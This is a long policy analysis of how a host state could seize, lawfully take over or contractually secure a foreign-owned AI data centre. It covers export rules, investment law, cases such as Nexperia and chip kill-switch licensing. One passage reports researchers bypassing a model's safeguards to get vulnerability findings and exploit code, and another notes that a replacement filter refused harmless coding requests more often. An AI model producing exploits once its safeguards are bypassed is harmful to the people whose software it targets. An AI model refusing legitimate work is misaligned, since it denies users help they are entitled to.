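These cases are imperfect guides to a data centre. A remote command has to reach the machine, and H could cut the cables to a building much more easily than a thief could find and remove every antenna on a harvester. The makers would have a stronger hold over H through replacement parts, which they could withhold without sending any signal.

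The country that the chips come from can block them by law. Richardson and colleagues studied 775 projects, and every AI project for which they could find processor details used American-designed processors, including projects with no American operator. An American export licence gives little security, since the government can revoke it without notice.

### The American measures of November 2026

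In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to how data centres abroad use their chips. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting them in other countries, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final" rule, so it already binds exporters, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and the bureau may still revise it.

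According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the site will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres already providing such computing have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

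"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. H's chips perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so each counts for 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore 750 chips, less than 1% of the site. Networked data centres that work as a single unit count together. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

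The rule would matter to H after a seizure because it also covers changes of use. If a site begins serving restricted customers after the chips arrive, the requirement applies even to a holder who had no part in the original purchase. H would therefore breach American law if it took the site and rented a large part of it to a Chinese company. H might not care about the breach itself, but the rule lists penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a place on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

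Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. If H were one of those countries, an American operator there could receive replacement chips without a licence, subject to reporting, but the same chips would need a licence if H's government were the buyer. Seizing the data centre would therefore end its exemption when H most needed spares.

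On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, President Trump said that American companies building data centres abroad would face a "tremendous tax". He had not yet told his own officials and did not explain how the tax would work or when it would start (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He singled out a planned data centre in Finland for objection. The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing, but none of its releases that day set out a policy (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). No measure putting the tax into effect was known by early December.

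For now, H should plan around the rule and treat the tax as a possibility. The exemption makes it easier for American companies to build in the five countries, but a tax would make it more expensive. A tax could also weaken one restraint on hosts, because a government that expects American investment to stop has less reason to leave the existing site alone.

### Model weights

The company can delete its model weights, or the keys that decrypt them, within seconds if it still has a connection to the site. H could not recreate the weights. Even with the whole site working normally, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145 days, and H would also need the data and the researchers.

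Officials who arrived while a model was running might be able to copy it, because the weights normally sit in the chips' memory in usable form. A company can guard against this with confidential computing, which protects data while the chips process it, though Chavez says the technique is not yet a complete answer. The company may also keep its best models out of H and serve H's users from another country, so that officials in H could not take those models' weights.

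The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how quickly users can lose access. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while a small number of partners used Mythos 5 to find and fix security flaws. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

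At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive gave no details of the security concern, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the directive. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. Late that evening Amazon's cloud division said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

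Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Every model Anthropic later tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit.

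Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the two sides settled the matter in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Customers regained access the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

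### How European governments reacted

The most outspoken European reactions came from politicians outside government. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) includes several of them. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister running for president, warned that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". The only serving government member in the article's collection, Benjamin Haddad, France's minister delegate for Europe, said that Europe could not settle for being a market for technology that others control.

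The European Commission was milder. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was assessing the practical effects and that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note that the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, published three days after the order, called the order a significant step towards making such cutoffs normal.

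Germany, France and the Netherlands had begun reducing their dependence before June by moving public-sector systems off Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). The Commission has since proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The top level would require a supply chain free of foreign interference, and government agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Chavez doubts that this would solve the problem, because a European-owned service may still depend on American chips, software and updates.

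European officials also asked Washington for assurances. Leaders at the G7 summit discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the best models. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. The first request from the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, was for guaranteed access to chips and models, but he got no guarantees, according to Reiners (2026) in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. Washington did promise the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as it met agreed security terms. Officials called that promise "ironclad", though no law backs it.

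Reiners thinks that Europeans read too much into the June order. He argues that officials reacted hastily to a reported security flaw with the only legal tool they had, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less harm to its own companies. He seems right about the motive, since the order also affected Americans and ended once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. But his argument is less reassuring about the US government's power to cut off its allies, because European users lost the models on a Friday evening without warning and would have lost them just as fast if the purpose had been to pressure their governments.

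H is in the same position. If H seized the data centre, S could cut off every user in H from the company's models by the end of the day, including hospitals and ministries that had nothing to do with the dispute. H should weigh those losses against whatever it gained from the machines.

### What the seized site could still do

Suppose that H takes the building intact, cuts the outside links and gets the servers to accept new software. The easiest work to resume would be running open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so H's 100,000 chips could run about 6,250 copies at once. The copies would run independently, so a broken chip would stop only one.

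Training a large model is much harder, because thousands of chips must work in step and one failure can halt them all. According to figures Meta published in 2024, a Llama 3 training job on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job using all of H's chips would stop every half hour. Meta still kept its cluster doing useful work more than 90% of the time, because its software saved progress and restarted the job after most faults. Engineers had to do substantial manual work only three times.

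H would probably lose that kind of software along with the company. If each interruption then wasted two hours, a job on the whole site would make almost no progress. H could split the site into ten jobs of 10,000 chips each. Each job would run for about five hours between interruptions, so it would make progress about 70% of the time, but one of these jobs would need nearly six years to match the training of Grok 4. H could adapt existing models to its own language or industries, which takes far less computing, but it could not expect to train a frontier model until it had rebuilt the operator's skills.

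The chips themselves would last longer than this might suggest. In Meta's figures, faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions and faults in their memory caused another 72. That is 220 failures among 16,384 chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. At that rate, H would lose around 25 chips a day. Even if every fault were permanent and H had no spares, 75% of the chips would still work after three years and 62% after five.

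Many such faults clear when technicians reset the chip, and new machines often fail more than those that have been running for a while, so the losses might be smaller. If only a third of the faults were permanent, 86% of the chips would survive five years. But H's inexperienced staff might let the coolant get dirty or the chips overheat, and a broken pump or power unit could idle a whole rack of 72 chips. H could keep some racks running with parts taken from others. The failure data cover only 54 days on one company's cluster, which is weak evidence for any five-year forecast.

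H would lose more money as its chips became obsolete than as they broke. As an illustration, if computing time on each chip were worth $2 an hour at first and H kept 60% of the original chips busy, the first year's work would be worth about $1.05 billion, less some $100 million for electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the hourly price then fell by 30% a year as better chips appeared, and 9% of the chips failed each year, each year's work would be worth about 64% of the year before. Five years would bring in about $2.6 billion before costs, two-thirds of it in the first two years. The present chip shortage could keep prices up for longer. A slow start would still be expensive for H, because the time spent getting the machines to work would be when their work was worth most.

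### A checklist for country H

H can improve its position most easily before construction. It could ask the company to train local engineers, keep a year's stock of spare parts on site and leave a copy of the management software with a third party. The company has good reason to refuse, because each measure makes the site easier to take. H could present the measures as protection against an order from S, which the company may also fear, and offer in return to limit the circumstances in which H may use them.

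| Layer | Who controls it | How fast they could withdraw it | Could H replace it? | What H should find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land, power and doors | H | Minutes to hours | No need, apart from any foreign-owned power plant | Who owns the power plant and services the cooling? |
| Network links | H at home; the company and foreign carriers abroad | Minutes to hours | Within weeks for domestic users | Which services fail without outside contact? |
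| Accounts and software | The company, under the law of S | Minutes | Probably within months | Will the servers accept other software? |
| Skilled staff | The company | Days | Slowly, unless H has trained its own | How many local engineers can run the site? |
| Firmware and drivers | The chip maker and the supplier state | Updates stop at once; installed versions keep working | No | Does H have copies of the current versions? |
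| Spare parts | The chip maker and the supplier state | New deliveries stop at once | Only by stripping other machines | How many months of spares are on site? |
| Model weights | The company | Seconds to hours | With open-weight models some months behind | Are the weights in H, and who holds the keys? |

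## Taking a data centre lawfully: powers, compensation and terms agreed in advance

Country H's officials need a power in domestic law to take the site. Even if H's own courts uphold the seizure, an international tribunal could order H to pay billions of dollars for breaching international law. The amount depends partly on matters that H can settle before construction, such as who signs the promise of AI access.

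### Powers in domestic law

Governments usually have several powers available. Nationalisation transfers ownership to the state, normally through an act of parliament, and the debate could give the company weeks to erase its servers. Emergency requisition lets officials use property temporarily in return for payment, but they generally have to show an emergency, and a broken promise of AI access may not count as one. Investment-security laws let a government review foreign ownership and sometimes undo it. In November 2022, Britain used its law to order the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which has a Chinese owner, to sell most of a Welsh factory it had taken over the year before. The sale took until 2024 to complete, and H would also need a buyer who could run the site.

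Trusteeship probably suits H best, because it replaces the managers but not the owner. In September 2022 Germany put the German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under the control of its energy regulator. Rosneft still owned the subsidiaries but could no longer direct them, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court upheld the measure in March 2023. A trustee can keep paying staff and suppliers under existing contracts, and H can later hand back the site without having to transfer ownership.

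If H has no such law, it should pass one before it signs anything. Tribunals judge an investor's expectations partly by the law in force when it invested, and a statute that H rushed through during a dispute would look like an attack on one company.

### When a taking becomes expropriation

Investment treaties are agreements, mostly between pairs of countries, that protect each side's investors in the other's territory. At least 2,608 are in force, according to the UN count that Quinn Emanuel cites. Most let the investor take the host government to international arbitration. The treaties typically allow H to expropriate the site if doing so serves a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and comes with compensation.

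Direct expropriation means taking the property itself. In an indirect expropriation, the investor keeps its title but loses most of the value or control, which tribunals call "substantial deprivation". Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, an analysis of the Nexperia case, takes examples from a 2007 award against Argentina, including a state running a company's daily operations or depriving it of control. A long trusteeship over the data centre would probably count as indirect expropriation, but a power cut of a few days probably would not.

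The rule would still apply if H cancelled a permit instead of sending in the police. After local protests, Peru revoked the decree that a Canadian company's silver mine depended on, and in 2017 a tribunal found that this was an indirect expropriation.

Treaties also promise "fair and equitable treatment", which a host can breach without depriving the investor of control. Specific promises strengthen such a claim, as Quinn Emanuel's account of Spain shows. Spain guaranteed prices for renewable power and then cut them after 2010. Investors who had relied only on the general scheme were more likely to lose their cases, while those who could point to an assurance about their own plant recovered money. The letters H writes to attract the company, which promise land, grid access and stable rules, would therefore be evidence against H.

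### Security exceptions

H would probably argue that access to frontier AI is a matter of national security. Whether that helps depends on the treaty. Some treaties exempt measures that the state itself "considers necessary" for its essential security, so a tribunal can review little beyond whether the state acted in good faith. Others let the tribunal decide whether the measure was necessary, and many older treaties have no exception at all.

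Two cases against India show how unpredictable the result can be. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that gave the company Devas the use of satellite spectrum, partly because India's armed forces wanted the frequencies. Investors sued under two treaties. One tribunal found that security needs justified taking 60% of the spectrum and that India owed compensation for the other 40%. The other tribunal, hearing Deutsche Telekom's claim, rejected the security defence. If H can show that its hospitals and armed forces need a quarter of the chips, it will have a better defence for taking a quarter than for taking the whole site.

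If the treaty has no exception, H could plead necessity under general international law. The standard statement of that law is the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. A state must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". H would struggle to show this if it could buy access from another company or run an open-weight model.

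### What H would owe, and whether anyone could collect it

Compensation normally means the market value of the investment just before the taking. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion. At that rate, H's 140-megawatt site would have cost about $5.3 billion, including roughly $3 billion for the chips. In the earlier illustration, the seized machines might do $2.6 billion worth of work in five years, so H would lose money if it paid full compensation.

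The compensation owed would fall over time as the chips lost value. If they lost 30% of their value each year, they would be worth about $1 billion after three years, and the whole site about $3.3 billion if everything else kept its value. A tribunal might instead value the business by its expected profits, which could give a higher figure.

If a treaty covered the company, it would not have to sue in H's courts. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. Courts in every member state must enforce an ICSID award like a final judgment of their own, without reviewing whether the tribunal was right. Winners usually enforce other awards under the New York Convention, which lets courts refuse on a few grounds, including public policy.

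States usually pay arbitration awards eventually. ICSID studied 253 of its own awards and found voluntary payment or a settlement in about 90% of the damages cases where it knew the outcome. The exceptions include rich countries as well as poor ones. Spain's unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in a single year, and it owed at least $1.3 billion. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which earns fees from such claims, acknowledges that a winner may still have to search for assets to seize. Courts generally allow creditors to take a state's commercial property but not its embassies or other official property. Franz Sedelmayer, a German investor, spent more than a decade pursuing Russian assets in several countries and recovered only part of his award.

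Arbitration is also slow. The Swedish power company Vattenfall brought a €4.3 billion claim over Germany's nuclear phase-out in 2012 and settled for €1.425 billion in 2021. After nine years, a data centre's original chips would be nearly worthless. The prospect of an award might deter H from seizing the site, but an award would not return the machines to the company while they were still useful.

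### Answering another state's breach

So far H has been defending an ordinary seizure. It would have a different argument if the government of S had broken a promise to H, because international law lets an injured state take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be unlawful. The International Law Commission's articles set these conditions:

- **Prior breach.** S must actually have broken an obligation that it owed to H under international law. If H acts on a mistaken belief that S did, H is the one in breach.
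- **Purpose.** H may act only to make S comply, and must stop once S does. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- **Notice.** H must first call on S to comply, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps to preserve its rights before those talks.
- **Proportionality.** The measure must be commensurate with H's injury, taking account of the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake.
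- **Reversibility.** As far as possible, H must choose measures that let it resume its own obligations later.
- **Limits.** H may not use force against S, violate fundamental human rights or breach the inviolability of diplomatic premises and archives. It must also respect any dispute procedure that it has agreed with S.

A temporary trusteeship over the site could meet several of these conditions. Selling the chips or copying the model weights could not easily meet the reversibility requirement. Proportionality would be harder to judge. A two-week interruption would hardly justify taking a $5 billion site, but permanent exclusion from frontier AI might.

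Showing a prior breach by S is likely to be the greatest obstacle. If the company stops serving H for its own reasons, the company has broken a contract, but S has not committed a breach. An order from S to stop would be a breach only if S had made H a binding promise of access, which a memorandum of understanding may not contain.

Even then, H would be taking property from a company to answer a breach by a state. Tribunals divided over this problem in three cases against Mexico, all of which Mexico lost. In 2002 Mexico taxed soft drinks sweetened with corn syrup, a product that American-owned companies made there, and defended the tax as a response to US restrictions on Mexican sugar. One tribunal accepted that a countermeasure could in principle defeat an investor's claim but rejected Mexico's defence, partly because the tax was disproportionate. The other two held that the treaty gave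 investors rights of their own, which Mexico could not suspend in response to US conduct.

The company could weaken H's position by owning the site through a subsidiary in a third country that has an investment treaty with H. A countermeasure excuses H only from obligations to the state that broke its promise, so H would still be in breach of its treaty with the third country. Quinn Emanuel advises investors to set up such structures early, because tribunals may treat restructuring during a dispute as an abuse.

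H can avoid these difficulties by withdrawing benefits that it was never legally bound to provide. It could, for example, refuse to approve an expansion or leave the company out of public contracts. Such acts need no prior breach to justify them, but they would put much less pressure on S.

### Nexperia

The Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia shows how a host government can take control of a foreign-owned technology company without buying or occupying anything. Nexperia, which the Chinese company Wingtech bought in 2019, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in Nijmegen and has factories in several countries.

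In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. US officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that they planned to extend the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. According to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), they also indicated that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption. The United States published the rule on 30 September, and the Dutch economics minister issued an order to Nexperia the same day.

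The minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for one year. The minister could block or reverse company decisions, while ordinary production continued. The Dutch government blamed the chief executive for improperly moving assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity (*Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

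The Act allows such orders in preparation for an emergency. The minister told parliament in written answers (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2025) that the government did not need to foresee a specific emergency, only a conceivable one. He also called the Act the only suitable and proportionate measure the government had examined. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, this stretches a law written for war, the threat of war and related circumstances.

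On 1 October, in a separate case, Nexperia itself petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. In February 2026 it ordered an investigation and kept these measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says that this is not expropriation, because Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares and has only temporarily lost its majority of votes. An investment tribunal would not have to accept that distinction, because it would consider how much control Wingtech had lost and for how long.

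China retaliated within days by banning Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting certain products. Nexperia made wafers in Europe but did much of its packaging in China, so the ban threatened European carmakers with a shortage. The Dutch suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, but the court's measures remained in force. The suspension followed talks in which China agreed to let supplies resume.

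The company had in effect split by then. The court-appointed officials say that Wingtech and local managers now control the Chinese subsidiaries, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. The lawsuits have multiplied:

- Wingtech claims more than $8 billion from the Dutch state, though Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that legal experts think full compensation unlikely.
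- In China, Wingtech is suing Nexperia for about $1.2 billion under a law against foreign sanctions. It wants the Dutch measures lifted or, failing that, Nexperia's operating companies transferred to it without payment.
- Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw parts of its Chinese lawsuit and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says the fines could total up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no effect in China.

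H could use a similar freeze to forbid the company to remove chips, revoke accounts or recall engineers, the steps most likely to leave the site useless. But the Dutch order could not make managers in China cooperate, and H's order would have no more power over administrators at the company's headquarters in S. H could also expect S to retaliate by withholding whatever H could not replace, such as software updates and spare parts.

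The Dutch also had advantages that H would lack. Nexperia was a Dutch company subject to a Dutch court, and its European managers wanted the court to act. At a foreign company's data centre, the senior staff would probably side with their employer. The Dutch government cited the chief executive's conduct to justify its order, so the case does not settle whether a host may seize a company's property because of a breach by the company's home state. No tribunal has yet ruled on Wingtech's treaty claim. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, it is doubtful that the order alone amounted to expropriation, because the minister had not blocked any decision.

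### The leased aircraft in Russia

Russia went further in 2022, after Western governments imposed sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. EU rules gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts with Russian airlines. On 10 March Russia banned the export of aircraft, and hundreds of planes owned by foreign lessors stayed in the country. Like the company in H's case, the lessors faced conflicting orders from their own governments and the state where their property stood.

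Many of the lessors claimed on their insurance. Six cases in London covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines with an insured value of over $4.5 billion. The lessors had one kind of cover for "war risks", such as detention by a government, and another for everything else. Each group of insurers argued that the other should pay. After a five-month trial, the judge found that the Russian government's ban had caused the loss and that the war-risk insurers were liable. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales' summary of the judgment, adds that Western sanctions did not prevent the war-risk insurers from paying.

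That ruling came more than three years after the loss, and the litigation has continued. *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* (Corry, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the two insurers failed to recover around $340 million after paying the lessor AerCap. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* reports that another trial was due to begin in October over whether lessors could claim directly under insurance that the Russian airlines had arranged.

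Russia kept using the planes. Most of those in the London cases were still in the country and carrying passengers in June 2025, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025). *Pourquoi la Russie refuse de rendre plus de 200 Airbus et Boeing* (Yehaiten, 2026) reports that more than 200 Western aircraft remained there in November 2026.

A host that accepts a breakdown in relations can therefore hold valuable foreign machines for years while others dispute who pays. H should be careful about copying Russia, though. An airliner can fly for decades, but a data centre's chips lose most of their value within a few years. Russian airlines also already had pilots and mechanics who knew the aircraft, whereas H would have few people able to run the data centre. And Russia had already lost most of its Western investment, while H presumably wants more data centres and could deter investors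 by seizing this one.

Insurance also weakens H's threat, because a company whose insurers would cover most of its loss has less reason to press S to restore access. H should find out what cover the company has before assuming that a seizure would cost it $5 billion.

### What the Gulf agreements contain

Governments have already agreed terms for large AI sites abroad, though the public record consists mainly of announcements. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. The US Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services from them. The UAE promised to align its national-security rules with those of the United States, including safeguards against chip diversion, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as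 large and powerful as those in the UAE.

The United States and Saudi Arabia announced a Strategic AI Partnership in November 2025. That month the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. The approval allowed each company to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors.

These published terms mostly protect the United States. They cover who operates the machines and who may use them, but state no remedy for the Gulf governments if Washington withholds chips or models. If Washington's "ironclad" promise to keep supplying the UAE with chips is only a political commitment, breaking it would not entitle the UAE to take countermeasures.

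The matching investment matters because it lets each government hold property that the other values, without needing a kill switch or a foreign army. If the UAE seized American data centres in Abu Dhabi, the United States would have Emirati-financed sites of at least the same size on its own territory. H is probably too small to ask S for such an exchange, but it should notice if S asks for one.

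### Digital embassies

A digital embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where a country keeps its data or computing abroad under its own law and with agreed immunity from the host. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty that protects the premises much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. Bahrain instead has a domestic law that allows a foreign country's law to apply to designated cloud services.

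Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would extend the idea of digital embassies to AI computing. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes the law's three kinds of hub. A private hub would operate only under the guest country's law, an extended hub would let an operator or its customers run work under that law, and a virtual hub would apply that law to foreign work in a shared facility. The Forum, which promotes digital embassies, recommends that each agreement settle immunities, access, data disclosure and disputes, and that guests be able to move their data and work elsewhere.

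These arrangements protect the guest from the host, so H could no longer threaten to take the data centre if it granted one for the whole site. A digital embassy is not automatically a diplomatic mission, but a treaty could give it the same protection. H could not then seize the site even as a countermeasure, because a state must respect diplomatic inviolability when responding to another state's breach. H could instead offer immunity for customers' data and model weights while keeping its rights over the building and chips. That would reassure the company about its most valuable secrets while H gave up little.

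H might also ask for its own digital embassy in a third country, to run its essential services if the site at home stopped working. The third country could still cut the electricity, since immunity keeps officials out of the building but doesn't guarantee its power supply.

### Contract terms that could replace seizure

H could get some of what a seizure offers by having the company agree in advance to a step-in right, which lets someone else take over a project when the operator stops meeting its obligations. Lenders often have such rights in infrastructure contracts. Because the company would have consented, a takeover within the agreed limits would be much harder to challenge as expropriation.

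The step-in right would be of little use without passwords and software, so the company could leave them in escrow with a third party who must release them on agreed conditions. The escrow agent should be outside both H and S, or an order from S could stop the release. Money is easier to hold than software, and a bank in a third country could guarantee to pay H whenever access stopped. This would compensate H without anyone intervening at the site.

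Arbitration under a contract can also be faster than a treaty claim. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally decides on urgent measures within 15 days of receiving the file. If H is a party to the contract with the company and has accepted those rules, either can use this procedure against the other.

The company will probably want political-risk insurance, which covers losses from expropriation and similar acts. Private insurers sell it, as do public bodies such as the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency. An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the investor's rights, so if the insurer is an agency of the government of S, that government would become H's creditor. H should ask that the policy not pay for a step-in that complies with the contract, because the company would otherwise be insured against the consequences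 of breaking its own promise.

S could use export licences to defeat the whole arrangement. H could therefore ask S to state in the licence that a step-in would not by itself end permission to use the chips or receive spare parts, as long as H kept restricted users out. S would probably still reserve the power to revoke the licence, but if S had also bound itself by treaty, the written condition would make revocation a recognisable breach.

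### A clause for country H

The following terms, in plain words, are what H might ask for. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Promise.** The company will offer users in H every model that it offers the public in S, at the same price and within 30 days of its release there.
2. **Trigger.** H may act if its users lose that access for 14 days because of an order or decision that singles them out, or for 90 days for any other reason. A monitor whom both sides have chosen must confirm the loss. H may not act if its own breach of the security terms caused the loss.
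3. **Notice.** H must give the company and S 30 days' written notice and offer to negotiate. During that time, the company may not remove equipment or disable the site, though it may delete its model weights, and H may not enter. Either side may go to an emergency arbitrator.
4. **First remedy.** If access has not returned when the notice expires, a bank pays H $40 million a month from a guarantee.
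5. **Second remedy.** After three months of payments, an administrator named in the contract takes over a quarter of the chips, and after six months the whole site. The company remains the owner, and the administrator pays rent into a blocked account. Nobody may copy model weights or customers' data.
6. **Return.** H hands back the site within 30 days of regaining access. If it has not regained access within two years, it may buy the site at a price set by an independent valuer.

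The payment is a little under half of what the site's work might be worth in its first year, so it would hurt the company without ruining it. If an order singled out H, the administrator would arrive on day 134 at the earliest, after 14 days without access, 30 days of notice and three months of payments. That is slow for a threat, though faster than treaty arbitration.

The suspension of June 2026 offers a rough test of the clause. Because Anthropic's models were unavailable to everyone, the 90-day trigger would have applied, and H could not have acted because the suspension lasted less than three weeks. If Anthropic had cut off only foreigners for the same period, H could have given notice on day 14, but access would have returned long before the notice expired. The clause would therefore have prevented a seizure during a short emergency, but still given H a remedy if the ban had lasted.

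The company might accept these terms in exchange for H's promise not to seize the site on any other ground. This would cap its losses, and its lenders could plan for them. S has much less reason to sign, because the promise of access would restrict its power to impose export controls, and even the EU failed to get such guarantees from Washington. H may have to settle for a contract with the company alone. H could then collect its payments and use its step-in right after an order from S, as long as the contract did not excuse the company for obeying such orders. But H would have no breach by S on which to base a countermeasure.

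## Building a kill switch into the chip

The contract terms above work only while somebody in H carries them out. After a seizure, H's officials control the building, so a government abroad that wants to stop the machines needs a switch inside the chips. Its designers must first choose between a switch that stops the chips when it receives an order and one that stops them unless it regularly receives permission to continue.

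### A command or an expiring permission

With a shutdown command, the keyholders (the governments that hold the secret keys) send a signed order, and every chip that receives it stops within seconds. But H can block the order by cutting the cables before its police go in.

An operating licence avoids this weakness. The chip runs only while it holds an unexpired signed permission, so H can't keep it running by blocking messages. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver must keep pressed for the train to move. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that chips need this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to machines that are shielded, offline and perhaps in an unknown place.

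If communications break down, chips that wait for a shutdown command keep running, while chips that need a licence eventually stop. A government that fears a seizure will prefer the licence, but the site will then depend on outsiders for as long as it operates. The licence is also slower, since a chip with six days of permission left will run for six more days. Designers could combine the two by letting a signed command cancel any remaining permission. If the host government blocked the command, the licence would still run out.

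### One licence from request to expiry

In Petrie's design, the chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero. A small circuit uses electrical noise to generate a nonce, a random number used only once. Its 128 bits give about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a repeat is practically impossible. Software at the site sends the nonce to the keyholders. If they agree to renew the allowance, they sign a message containing the nonce and the new allowance, and the site passes the signed message to the chip.

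The chip checks the licence's signature against a public key built into its circuits. It accepts the licence only if the signature is valid for the permitted amount together with the nonce the chip has just generated. It then adds the permitted amount to its allowance, subtracts one for each operation, and halts when the allowance reaches zero.

The nonce prevents the operator from using a licence twice, because an old signature will not match a new nonce. The exchange contains no secrets, so the messages can travel over H's own network, by satellite or on a storage device carried by hand. A data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security could still receive licences.

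Because the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, the company could disable the servers by restarting them from abroad at the first news of a seizure. To prevent this, H would have to cut the network links first. It would then have to keep the electricity steady, since a single power failure would stop every chip until the keyholders issued new licences. This feature is a nuisance in normal operation because technicians restart machines to clear faults and install updates. The keyholders would therefore have to answer small requests around the clock, even if each licence lasted a month.

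An operator could abuse those requests by reporting restarts that never happened and collecting spare licences. Designers should therefore cap the allowance a chip can hold. A random nonce also doesn't reveal which chip generated it, so a smuggled chip could use a licence meant for a declared one. Keyholders could limit the licences for each site, which would at least keep total use within what they had approved.

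Designers must also decide what the allowance counts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists energy, arithmetic operations and data transfers among the possibilities. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) chose clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. Petrie's sample licence permits 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

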